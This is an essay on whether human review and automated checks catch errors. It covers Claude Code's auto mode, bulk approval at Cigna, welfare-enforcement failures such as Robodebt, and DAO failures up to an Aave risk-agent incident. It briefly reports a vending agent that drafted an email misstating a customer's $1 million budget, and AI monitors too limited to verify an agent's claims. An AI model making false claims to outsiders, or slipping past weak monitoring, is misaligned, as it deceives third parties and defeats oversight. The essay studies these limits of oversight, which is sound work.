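Human review is worth even less if a good automated check comes first. Suppose the retailer had a check that stopped 89% of the 200 errors, leaving 22. If a clerk then caught 5% of those, as the testers did with the commands the classifier allowed, she would stop about one error a month for $30,000.

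These rates may not hold for refunds. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous to anyone who reads it, while a wrong refund usually looks just like a correct one. An experienced clerk might catch more errors than the testers because she knows the policy, or fewer because nothing about the request stands out. The classifier's 89% may not apply to these decisions either, because it measures how well a model recognises dangerous software commands, which is a different task from deciding who is entitled to a benefit or a loan.

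Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, rather than leave them to auto mode. In its article on the earlier version, it warned that auto mode was no "drop-in replacement for careful human review" for such changes. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests for approval do not make people safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

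Some of Anthropic's customers still have a person review similar kinds of action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their examples show what enthusiastic users still review rather than what works best.

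### Automation bias and bulk approval

People were poor at checking software long before AI agents. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of examining the case oneself, and it causes two kinds of error. A person may fail to act because the system gave no warning, as when a clerk ignores a customer's mention of smoke because the agent did not flag it. A person may also follow the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, as when a clerk rejects a claim as late on the agent's advice, although the delivery date on her screen shows that the claim was on time.

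*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares 41 policy documents that call for human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. It concludes that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. In London, for example, police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

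People with the power to overrule software can catch its mistakes, but an organisation cannot assume that its own staff will use that power well. Green cites evidence that American judges often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which leads to more people in detention. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by contrast, child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that predicts which children are at risk.

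Green also argues that weak oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system, because officials can point to the person who checks it. He does not want governments to leave decisions to algorithms instead. He proposes requiring an agency to show evidence that its form of human oversight works, then submit the plan for public approval before using the algorithm. A retailer could similarly measure its clerks' catch rate before relying on their sign-off.

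The American health insurer Cigna is an extreme example of bulk sign-off. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that an algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

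One of those claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, himself a doctor, appealed to Cigna and lost, then went to an outside reviewer, who found the test was justified. The process took seven months. Few people go that far, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. The company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases each had handled, which gave them a reason to sign quickly.

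Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. In 2025 a federal judge let part of a proposed class action go ahead, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence when they filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August, and the court had not ruled on whether Cigna broke the law.

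If the reporting is right, even a fully alert doctor at Cigna could not have spotted a wrongful refusal without the patient's file, so fatigue was not the main problem. Removing the signatures would have left patients with almost the same protection, but it would have made it obvious that software was deciding.

### When review works

A reviewer needs few enough cases to read each one properly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day to check with one that sends about 500. The second may be less safe, because a dangerous action late in the day reaches someone who has got used to clicking "approve". Microsoft has argued for sending people only high-impact or uncertain actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

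At the refund desk, a clerk who reviewed only the 1,000 doubtful requests would have almost ten minutes for each, instead of less than one. Slower review costs more per request, but it can still cost less per error caught. Suppose a quick look costs $3 per request and catches 13.6% of errors, while a careful review costs $10 and catches 80%. The doubtful requests contain 120 errors. The quick look would stop 16 of them at about $184 each, and the careful review would stop 96 at about $104 each.

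The reviewer also needs to see enough of the case to recognise an error. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A refund for a missing parcel may look reasonable until the clerk sees that the same customer has reported eight others missing this year. This is a good reason to have people review whole plans, or a customer's whole history, instead of individual steps. Developers may reject so many of Claude Code's plans because a plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve.

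Requests for approval should state the consequences in plain words. A clerk can judge "Pay $480 to a bank account; we probably cannot get it back" more easily than a line of code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether each action can be undone, so that people can save their attention for the irreversible ones.

The reviewer needs some information that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent writes "parcel returned, kettle damaged", a clerk who reads only that summary will approve the refund. If she opens the warehouse record, she may find that no parcel arrived. The retailer could also have her decide some cases before she sees the agent's answer, which would make it harder for her to defer to it.

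The clerk must be able to refuse sign-off without being penalised. If the retailer scores her only on completed cases, she loses out whenever she stops to investigate. If it plants known errors to measure her catch rate, it could reward her for finding them. The planted errors would also keep her alert, because real errors are rare. The retailer should plant them late in the shift as well as early, or it will miss the effect of fatigue.

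### The dispute over the human in the loop

Andon Labs, which runs vending machines and cafés, expects companies to eventually stop requiring human approval. Its company profile, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, its founders argued that if agents become a thousand times faster than people, a company that waits for human approval will lose most of the benefit. Andon therefore wants to run autonomous businesses now, while they are small, to learn how they go wrong and build controls that do not depend on a person.

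The Claude Code study gives this view considerable support. A safeguard that stops one dangerous action in seven can be worse than none if it leads an organisation to believe that no others are needed. People may also add little once an agent is good at a task. Petersson told Fortune in June 2026 that he doubted humans could run Anthropic's vending machine much better than the agent does.

Andon Labs' 2025 safety report describes a vending agent that wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms for a customer who supposedly had $1 million to spend on them. A human reviewer stopped the email. But the agents produced far too much text for the staff to read, so other AI models monitored them as well. Those models received only short stretches of conversation, so they often could not determine whether an agent's statements were true.

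The founders' argument about speed is a prediction about what companies will do. It does not show that careful review is useless, and it is weaker for some decisions than for others. For example, a customer can wait an hour for a refund, so the retailer gains little by deciding in a second.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed the benefits and risks of agents with different degrees of autonomy. They concluded that the risks to people grow as people give up control, partly because errors compound and steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy to offset these risks, and they favour agents that leave people some control.

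In 1980, American warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked the warning against other systems and found that it was false. Human review worked well here because the alarm was rare, the people had independent information, and they could refuse to act on the computers' warning. A clerk reviewing her 300th refund of the day has none of these advantages unless the retailer provides them.

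*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also argues for keeping people involved, and blames much of the problem on developers who judge agents by speed and accuracy and treat human oversight as a separate matter. On this view, the low catch rate in the Claude Code study is a reason to design better requests for approval. The 60% catch rate in the independent experiment suggests there is room for improvement, although nobody has shown that better design would raise reviewers' catch rate to the classifier's 89%.

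The two sides disagree less about a refund desk than their slogans suggest. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. An agent that can only look up orders and pay refunds up to $50 falls well short of that definition, even if nobody approves the payments. Andon wants strong controls on agents, but not controls that wait for a person.

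They disagree more about an agent like Claude Code, which writes and runs its own code. Auto mode keeps some limits on it, but a second AI model enforces many of them, and that model sometimes treats a vague request as permission. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people must keep the ability to say no. Claude Code's developers still have that ability, since they can require their own approval for any type of action, but they must choose those types before the agent starts work.

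## How automated enforcement has failed in public agencies

Welfare and tax agencies let software stop payments and demand money long before AI agents existed. Courts, ombudsmen and public inquiries have since examined several of these systems, so their failures are unusually well documented. Most of the systems examined ran on fixed rules.

A rule goes through several stages before it becomes an automatic penalty. Parliament writes the law, and policy staff decide what it means in practice. Analysts turn that into "business rules", a written description of what the program should do. Programmers turn these into code, which acts on whatever data it receives. Code that follows the business rules perfectly can still issue an unlawful penalty if somebody misread the law at an earlier stage, or if the law has changed since.

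### An Australian law that the software ignored

Australians on unemployment benefits have to look for work, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Since July 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for those who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) makes the policy, and another agency, Services Australia, pays and cancels the benefits. Private companies called providers deal with most job seekers from day to day.

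If a job seeker misses a task without a valid reason, her provider records a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether she can meet her requirements. If it decides that she can, she enters the "penalty zone". There, the first failure costs her one week's payment, the second costs two weeks' and the third cancels the payment. She then has to reapply and go four weeks without payment, a loss of roughly A$1,400 to A$1,700 for most people at 2025 rates.

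Until 8 April 2022, the law required Services Australia to impose the penalty if a job seeker in this position had no reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect that day changed "must" to "may" in the law. Officers then had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if she did not, whether cancelling her payment was an appropriate response. The government gave the example of somebody who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

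The software allowed for only the first of these decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that once an officer recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment immediately. The officers did not consider whether cancellation was appropriate. A person took part in each case, which would have satisfied an auditor who checked only for human involvement, but nobody made the decision that the law required.

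### Who could have stopped it

DEWR's policy staff believed the amendment only brought the law into line with existing practice. They assumed the department's lawyers knew how the software worked. The lawyers, who assumed the policy staff understood the new wording, did not consider its effect on automatic cancellations.

Services Australia came closest to preventing the error. When it saw a draft in April 2021, it asked DEWR about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". The two agencies met four days later, and DEWR repeated that it did not intend any process to change. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

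Routine testing was unlikely to reveal the problem. DEWR tested the software against its business rules, and neither agency had changed its processes to reflect the amendment, so a program that did not allow for the new discretion could still pass. Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in law, but it also believed the automatic cancellations were lawful.

One test case based on the new law would have exposed the gap. A tester could have invented a job seeker who had no reasonable excuse but whose payment ought to continue, then tried to enter a decision to continue it. Similarly, if the retailer changes its refund policy from "refuse late claims" to "late claims may be refused", a tester should submit a late claim that deserves to succeed and check whether the agent can pay it.

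Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024, but it did not pause the cancellations until 4 July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped as soon as it heard of the risk, but was clear that it should have acted on the draft advice. He criticised the department for making job seekers bear the risk instead of bearing it itself.

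The 2022 law also required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding safeguards for people who use digital employment services. DEWR delayed the framework so that it would match a wider government policy on automation. DEWR said it consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses later that autumn.

### Why the totals differ

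DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* gives the official count for this error as 985 cancellations affecting 964 people. Other totals are higher but compatible with this one, because they count different things. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported 1,009 people. In March 2025 ACOSS, which represents welfare organisations, put the number affected by newly disclosed failures at over 10,000. That September, the Guardian reported an analysis with a total of more than 300,000.

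| Number of people | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 964 | Cancellations for persistent failures, without the discretion that the law required, from April 2022 to July 2024 |
| 1,009 | The same 964, plus 45 whose payments the system cancelled under another rule after the July 2024 pause |
| 1,165 | Two older software errors that kept people in the penalty zone too long |
| Over 10,000 | Further types of penalty that DEWR paused in March 2025 |
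| More than 300,000 | An estimate for cancellations under a separate four-week rule |

Under the four-week rule, people whose payments are already on hold have four weeks to contact their provider again or meet another "reconnection requirement". The four weeks should start when they learn of the requirement, but from December 2020 the system started counting too early. The Ombudsman says this gave people two fewer days to comply.

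The Antipoverty Centre (2026) reports in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled in a single year under the resumed rules. At that rate, a total of about 300,000 between December 2020 and September 2024 is plausible. But people who were never going to get in touch would have lost their payments two days later anyway, so the number who would have kept their money if the software had counted correctly is probably much smaller.

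The same caution applies to the 964, since an officer who had considered their circumstances might still have cancelled some of the payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that DEWR reviewed every case and recommended immediate compensation in 651, about two-thirds. In the others, DEWR either lacked the information to decide or considered the cancellation appropriate.

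The cancellations fell heavily on people the new discretion might have protected. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness or mental illness.

DEWR has corrected the dates, and it resumed cancellations under the four-week rule on 26 October 2026, according to its *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*. Cancellations for persistent failures remain paused. In Duggan's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the head of DEWR said he expected them to resume in early 2027, with human involvement where the law requires it.

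### Robodebt

Under Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme, the welfare agency used software between 2015 and 2019 to find people who had supposedly been overpaid and to demand the money back. The scheme relied on a calculation that never had a legal basis, whereas the rule that led to the cancellations was lawful until Parliament changed it.

A person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only her annual income. The software divided that income by 26 and treated the result as what she had earned in each fortnight.

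Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights of the financial year, truthfully reporting no income. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 for which she reported none.

Suppose a recipient's full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. She has no income for 13 fortnights, so she is entitled to the full A$500 in each. The software wrongly uses an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only A$50. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each fortnight and bills her A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

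Averaging could also produce errors for someone who claimed benefits all year. Under the same rules, a casual worker who earns A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next is entitled to A$500 in total. If the software spreads her earnings evenly, it calculates an entitlement of only A$100 and a false debt of A$400. Averaging can also hide real debts. If she earned A$200 in one fortnight without reporting it and nothing in the next, she would owe A$50, but the software would average her earnings to A$100 and find no debt.

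Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to investigate, and they could ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the agency told people to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes years after they had left the job. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, the software could use an average of their income. The agency went from about 20,000 such reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

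The royal commission that investigated the scheme called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". However, a clerk who only signed off each averaged calculation would have approved the same false debts. Staff had previously protected people by looking for evidence of what each person earned in each fortnight.

Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against his decisions, which remained unpublished, and the scheme continued for more than two years. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, after a recipient sued in the Federal Court.

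When that court approved a class action settlement in June 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Information Age gives a higher total of 526,000 people, which probably includes those whose debts were not based on averaging.

The government refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation under the 2021 settlement. The royal commission then uncovered new evidence of what officials had known, and victims went back to court. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, which brought total compensation to A$587 million. According to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the government also plans to make compensation tax-free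 for about 125,000 victims.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. State law imposed penalties of up to four times the amount involved on people who had deliberately lied to obtain benefits, so the agency needed evidence of intent as well as overpayment.

MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records. In some cases it spread earnings evenly over several weeks, much as Robodebt did. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that they had stopped using when they found work. If they did not answer within about ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without evidence that they had meant to deceive anyone.

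Officials chose these conditions and decided that the software's findings needed no human approval. They also used the findings to seize wages and tax refunds. Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency ended fully automatic fraud findings a few months later.

The agency later reviewed 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and concluded that 85%, or about 34,000, were wrong. It refunded roughly $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. By then, some claimants had gone bankrupt.

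### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software played a smaller part in the harm. The tax authority paid benefits towards childcare costs and demanded them back from parents whose paperwork was incomplete. It interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to repay all of it.

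From 2013, a statistical model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. It used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as an input, which the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. Officials reviewed the applications it scored as high-risk and could stop the payments.

The model therefore influenced whom the authority investigated, but officials demanded the money and often refused parents a payment plan. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of hundreds of families because it suspected the childminding agency they used, not because of a risk score. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually got little help.

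In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of those families, and one of the tax authority's own lawyers advised that it had acted wrongly. Most of the affected parents had to wait for a parliamentary inquiry in 2020, which described an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000.

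Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but it would not have helped a parent who owed €200 and received a demand for €10,000.

### British families who had apparently emigrated

In a more recent British case, travel records misled the tax authority, HMRC. Families generally lose child benefit if they leave the UK for more than eight weeks. In 2025 HMRC compared its list of recipients with Home Office travel data and stopped payments to about 23,500 families who appeared to have left without returning.

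Many of the parents had come home. Some had flown out of Belfast and returned through Dublin, then crossed a land border that has no routine passport checks. Others had booked a flight but never boarded it. During a trial, HMRC had checked payroll records, which could show that a parent was still working in Britain, but it dropped this check when it expanded the scheme.

Software that uses mostly accurate records can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a million families travel abroad and 5,000 of them emigrate. If the records miss 1% of the other families' returns, the software will flag 9,950 families who came home as well as the 5,000 who emigrated. About two-thirds of the flagged families will be innocent.

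Checking a second source of evidence can greatly reduce errors. If checking payroll records cleared 90% of the families who had returned and none of those who had emigrated, only 995 innocent families would remain on the list, about 17% of the total. HMRC apologised after journalists reported the errors in October 2025. It restored the payroll check and began giving families a month to respond before stopping their payments.

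### Why these systems failed

Automation can easily remove discretion because code needs a definite condition. A programmer can code "must cancel after the third failure" directly, but "may cancel" doesn't specify when to cancel. If nobody supplies a condition, the simplest program cancels every time. An AI agent could consider a person's circumstances, so it would suit such a rule better than a fixed program, but it is less clear whether the law would allow this. The Ombudsman's guidance says Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and it advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one.

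Most of these systems also treated a proxy as a fact. They treated an average as proof of fortnightly pay, an unanswered message as proof of dishonesty, and a missing travel record as proof of emigration. Each could have been a sensible reason to look into a case, but agencies caused harm by acting on it without checking. At the refund desk, an unusually high number of returns might justify asking a customer some questions, but it would not show that she had lied about the latest one.

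The agencies then left it to the accused to correct the mistake. This suited them because it was cheap, and because a failure to reply seemed to confirm the software's finding. But people who didn't reply may have moved house, fallen ill, stopped checking an old account or not understood the letter. The agencies often had the power to get the missing evidence themselves from an employer or another department.

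Whether an agency stops payments before or after people can reply matters as much as the accuracy of its data. Suppose software flags 1,000 people, of whom 600 have done nothing wrong, and 360 of those 600 can prove it within a month. Stopping payments immediately would harm all 600, including the 360 whom the agency later repays, whereas waiting a month for replies would harm 240. The agency could reduce that number further by looking for evidence itself before it penalises anyone who has not replied.

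In most of these cases, warnings came early and from people in a position to know. They tended to fail because the agency could treat each one as a single dispute or postpone dealing with it, while the savings from the system were immediate. Carney's rulings applied only to individual recipients, so the government could lose those cases and keep charging everyone else. When an appeal reveals a faulty calculation, the agency should check every other case that used it.

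### Officials make mistakes too

These failures do not establish that people would have decided better. In Michigan, the agency also reviewed 22,589 fraud findings in which a person had taken some part, and 44% were wrong. That is about half the software's error rate, but still intolerable in any system that accuses people of fraud. The comparison is also imperfect, because the cases staff handled may have differed from those the software decided alone.

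The Australian framework depended on human judgement long before the final cancellation, and much of that judgement was poor. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that other decision-makers overturned a high proportion of providers' decisions. Between July and September 2024, when Services Australia found that a person could not meet their requirements, 61% of those findings resulted from information the person had only just disclosed. Talking to an official could bring out facts that the provider had missed or failed to record, but the Ombudsman noted that the result often depended on how well job seekers could explain their private difficulties to a stranger.

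In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions withdrew almost 200 fines it had issued to benefit claimants between 2023 and 2025. Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026) reports that the department blamed procedural errors and insufficient evidence, both of which can occur without automation.

Slow decisions can be harmful even when they are correct. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs was testing AI on a backlog of 82,645 unprocessed claims, according to a headline in iTnews. In 2022, a royal commission on suicide among veterans had already urged the government to clear the department's backlog because waiting caused distress. Software that quickly approves straightforward claims could considerably help veterans who are entitled to money.

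A fixed rule repeats its errors exactly, so they can be easier to trace than errors made by hundreds of officials. DEWR identified all 985 cancellations once it looked. An agency that plans to replace its clerks with software should first measure how often they are wrong and how long they take. Otherwise it can't tell whether the software is an improvement.

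## How organisations run by blockchain code have failed

When lawyers found the error in Australia's benefit cancellations, officials could pause the system and pay people back. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) may have no official who can do either, because smart contracts hold the money and carry out the rules. DAOs have lost money through faulty code, captured votes, auctions without bidders and a repair that had to wait a week. In March 2026, an automated update at the lending service Aave failed in a new way.

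### How a DAO decides and acts

Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) describe the usual steps of a DAO decision in *DAO-AI*. An eligible member submits a proposal, and the community debates it in an online forum. Token holders then vote, usually with one vote per token. The proposal passes if it wins enough support and the number of tokens voted meets a minimum, called a quorum. Smart contracts then carry out the decision, in some DAOs only after a set delay called a timelock.

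Suppose a DAO has issued a million tokens and requires a quorum of 4% and a simple majority. If the holders of 50,000 tokens vote, the quorum is met and 25,001 tokens win the vote. Someone with about 2.5% of the tokens could then decide how to spend the whole treasury.

Turnout in DAO votes is normally low, and Capponi and colleagues cite research in which it often falls well below 10% of eligible members. Many DAOs let token holders delegate their votes to someone more active, but *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) cites studies showing that a few delegates then hold much of the voting power. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls token-weighted voting "inherently plutocratic" because people with more tokens get more votes.

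### The DAO and the Ethereum fork

The DAO, launched in April 2016, was a venture capital fund whose investors would vote on which projects to support. Within a month, it had raised more than $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, from over 11,000 people.

The DAO's code let investors withdraw their share, but it paid them before updating their balance. An investor could request another withdrawal before the code recorded the first, and so collect the same balance repeatedly.

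Researchers warned of weaknesses in the code in May, and a blog post on 9 June described this type of flaw. Programmers had proposed fixes by 14 June, but the members still had to approve them. On 17 June an attacker was able to take 3.6 million ether without any approval, about a third of the fund and worth roughly $50 million at the time.

The code held the stolen ether in a separate account for at least 28 days, which gave the Ethereum community time to argue about what to do. Most of the community adopted a "fork", a change to the blockchain itself. On 20 July the fork moved The DAO's ether to a contract from which the original investors could reclaim it. A minority rejected the change and kept the old blockchain running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

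Few organisations could count on such a rescue. It required people all over the world to install new software for the sake of one fund, and it worked partly because that fund held a large share of all ether.

### Votes that somebody could buy or borrow

Build Finance, a small DAO that funded new ventures, lost its treasury in February 2022 without any fault in its code. One member collected enough tokens to control its votes and proposed giving himself the power to create new tokens. The proposal passed on the second attempt. He then issued more than a billion tokens, sold the DAO's holdings and made about 160 ether, or $470,000. Other members asked him to return the money, but he did not.

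Two months later, an attacker used flash loans to take control of Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency. A borrower takes out and repays a flash loan within a single transaction. If the borrower cannot repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender needs no collateral. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion, converted it into more than two-thirds of the votes, approved a proposal that handed over Beanstalk's assets, and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $76 million.

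Beanstalk's emergency rule did include a delay, as a two-thirds majority could carry out a proposal only once it was at least a day old. The attacker waited that day, but the delay came before the vote, when the proposal had no support and gave members little cause for alarm. Once the votes appeared, the proposal was executed immediately. A delay after the vote would have given members a chance to react, and counting only tokens that voters had held before the proposal would have made the borrowed tokens useless.

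### MakerDAO's auctions without bidders

MakerDAO lends a currency called Dai, designed to be worth $1, to people who deposit ether or other assets as collateral. In 2020, a borrower who owed $100 had to keep at least $150 of ether on deposit. If the ether's value fell below that, the software auctioned it to recover the debt and a 13% penalty. In a normal auction, the borrower got back what was left, about $37.

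On 12 March 2020, as investors panicked over the pandemic, ether lost more than 40% of its value in a day. The fall triggered thousands of auctions and led so many people to use the blockchain at once that fees soared and many automated bidding programs stopped working. A few bidders noticed that they had no competition and offered almost nothing, and the software accepted their bids because it had no minimum price.

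Those bidders took about $8.3 million of ether. Many borrowers got nothing back, and MakerDAO was left with more than $5 million of Dai not backed by collateral. It covered the gap by selling new governance tokens. In September 2020 its token holders voted against compensating the borrowers.

The auctions needed competing bidders to produce a fair price, but the event that made the auctions necessary also drove bidders away. A test on an ordinary day would not have revealed this. The retailer could face a similar problem if a snowstorm delayed thousands of parcels and also took down the courier's tracking system. A refund agent that treats a missing tracking record as proof of a lost parcel would then refund nearly everyone who asked.

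### Compound's delayed repair

Compound, another lending service, rewards its users with its own tokens. At the end of September 2021, an upgrade that token holders had approved went live with a mistake that let some users claim far more tokens than they had earned. About 280,000 tokens, worth around $80 million, were available to claim.

Compound's developers soon understood the problem but had no power to stop the payments. A group of trusted members could pause borrowing and some other functions, but not the rewards. Any change required roughly two days of review, three days of voting and a two-day timelock. On 3 October, during this wait, somebody triggered a routine function that topped up the pool with another 200,000 tokens. That brought the total exposed to about $150 million, although some users returned what they had received.

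The timelock accounted for only two of those seven days, but it kept even an approved repair from taking effect at once. The faulty upgrade had earlier passed through the same delay, which can catch an error only if someone uses the time to look for it.

### A 2.85% error at Aave

Aave, which also lends against collateral, lets automated "risk agents" make some routine adjustments. The one that failed on 10 March 2026 followed a formula, so it was closer to a fixed rule than to an AI agent.

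It managed a safety limit on the price of wstETH, a token that represents ether earning rewards. As the rewards build up, each wstETH is worth slightly more ether. If someone could fake a sudden jump in this exchange rate, they could borrow more than their collateral was worth. Aave therefore caps the rate:

cap = stored rate + permitted growth per second × seconds since the stored date

When the market rate is above the cap, Aave uses the cap instead. The formula for the cap gives a sensible result only if the stored rate is from the stored date.

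Aave's members had voted to automate these settings in Aave DAO's *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*, a proposal from the risk management company Chaos Labs. The agent received its final authorisation on 10 March and made its first update about two hours later, at 11:46 UTC.

The stored rate was out of date. According to *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs' account of the incident, the company's software correctly worked out that the rate should rise from 1.1572 to 1.2282, its value seven days earlier. That was a rise of 6.1%, but the smart contract allowed only 3% every three days. The agent therefore raised the rate to 1.1919, the maximum allowed, but still attached the date from seven days earlier.

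| | Stored rate | Stored date | Resulting cap | Market rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.1572 | More than a year old | Above the market rate | About 1.2285 |
| Intended update | 1.2282 | Seven days earlier | About 1.230 | About 1.2285 |
| Actual update | 1.1919 | Seven days earlier | 1.1939 | About 1.2285 |

Chaos Labs gives wstETH's normal growth as 0.06% to 0.08% a week, so the true rate had last been 1.1919 roughly ten months earlier. The formula treated that figure as a week old and added only a week's permitted growth. The update was meant to refresh settings that were out of date but harmless, and it caused Aave to price wstETH about 2.85% too low.

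The contract checked the new settings, requiring among other things that the rate not exceed the market rate and that the date be no more than 180 days old. Both values passed, but nothing on the blockchain checked whether together they produced a cap below the market rate.

The 3% limit was meant to stop anyone who took over the update system from raising the rate sharply. Chaos Labs had tightened it from 5% to prepare for the launch. Under the old limit, the stored rate could have risen to about 1.2151, and the underpricing would have shrunk to about 0.9%.

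### Why so small an error was enough

Many holders of wstETH multiply their rewards by borrowing ether against it, exchanging the ether for more wstETH, depositing that and borrowing again. Since the prices of the two assets normally move together, Aave lets them borrow almost as much as their collateral is worth.

Suppose a borrower may owe up to 95% of the value of their collateral. With collateral worth $100, the limit is $95, so a debt of $93 is safe. If Aave values the same collateral at $97.15, the limit falls to $92.29 and the borrower is over it, although neither the debt nor the market price has changed.

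Anyone may then liquidate the position by repaying some of the debt and taking collateral at a small discount. Automated programs compete to do this. *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), by LlamaRisk, another company that advises Aave on risk, counted 47 liquidations in about two minutes, which covered 34 accounts and repaid $26.6 million of debt.

The $26 million in headlines such as The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) is the amount liquidated. The borrowers lost much less, $1.03 million in total according to LlamaRisk. For each $100 of debt, a liquidator was entitled to collateral that Aave priced at $101 but that was worth about $104. About three-quarters of the borrowers' loss came from this underpricing and the rest from the 1% bonus that liquidators earn.

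Chaos Labs paused the agent's updates at 13:13, and staff restored the correct price at 15:54. People were monitoring the system, and LlamaRisk noticed the liquidations within minutes, but they had already finished.

Rekt's anonymous article *Aave* says that the agent's predecessors in Aave's automated risk system had delivered more than 1,200 updates without an incident. If every update carried the same risk, that record would give 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 400 goes wrong. But this was the first update to a setting that had been stale for over a year, so the earlier ones offered little evidence about it. Rekt also repeats a report that the software had computed a similar mismatch a month earlier, before the agent was connected. If so, a review of the trial output could have caught the fault before the agent had any authority.

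### What the reviewers proposed

LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) recommends simulating each update before it takes effect. Engineers can run the update on a copy of the blockchain and check whether the new cap is below the market rate. The fault was predictable from the numbers, so this check would have caught it with little effort.

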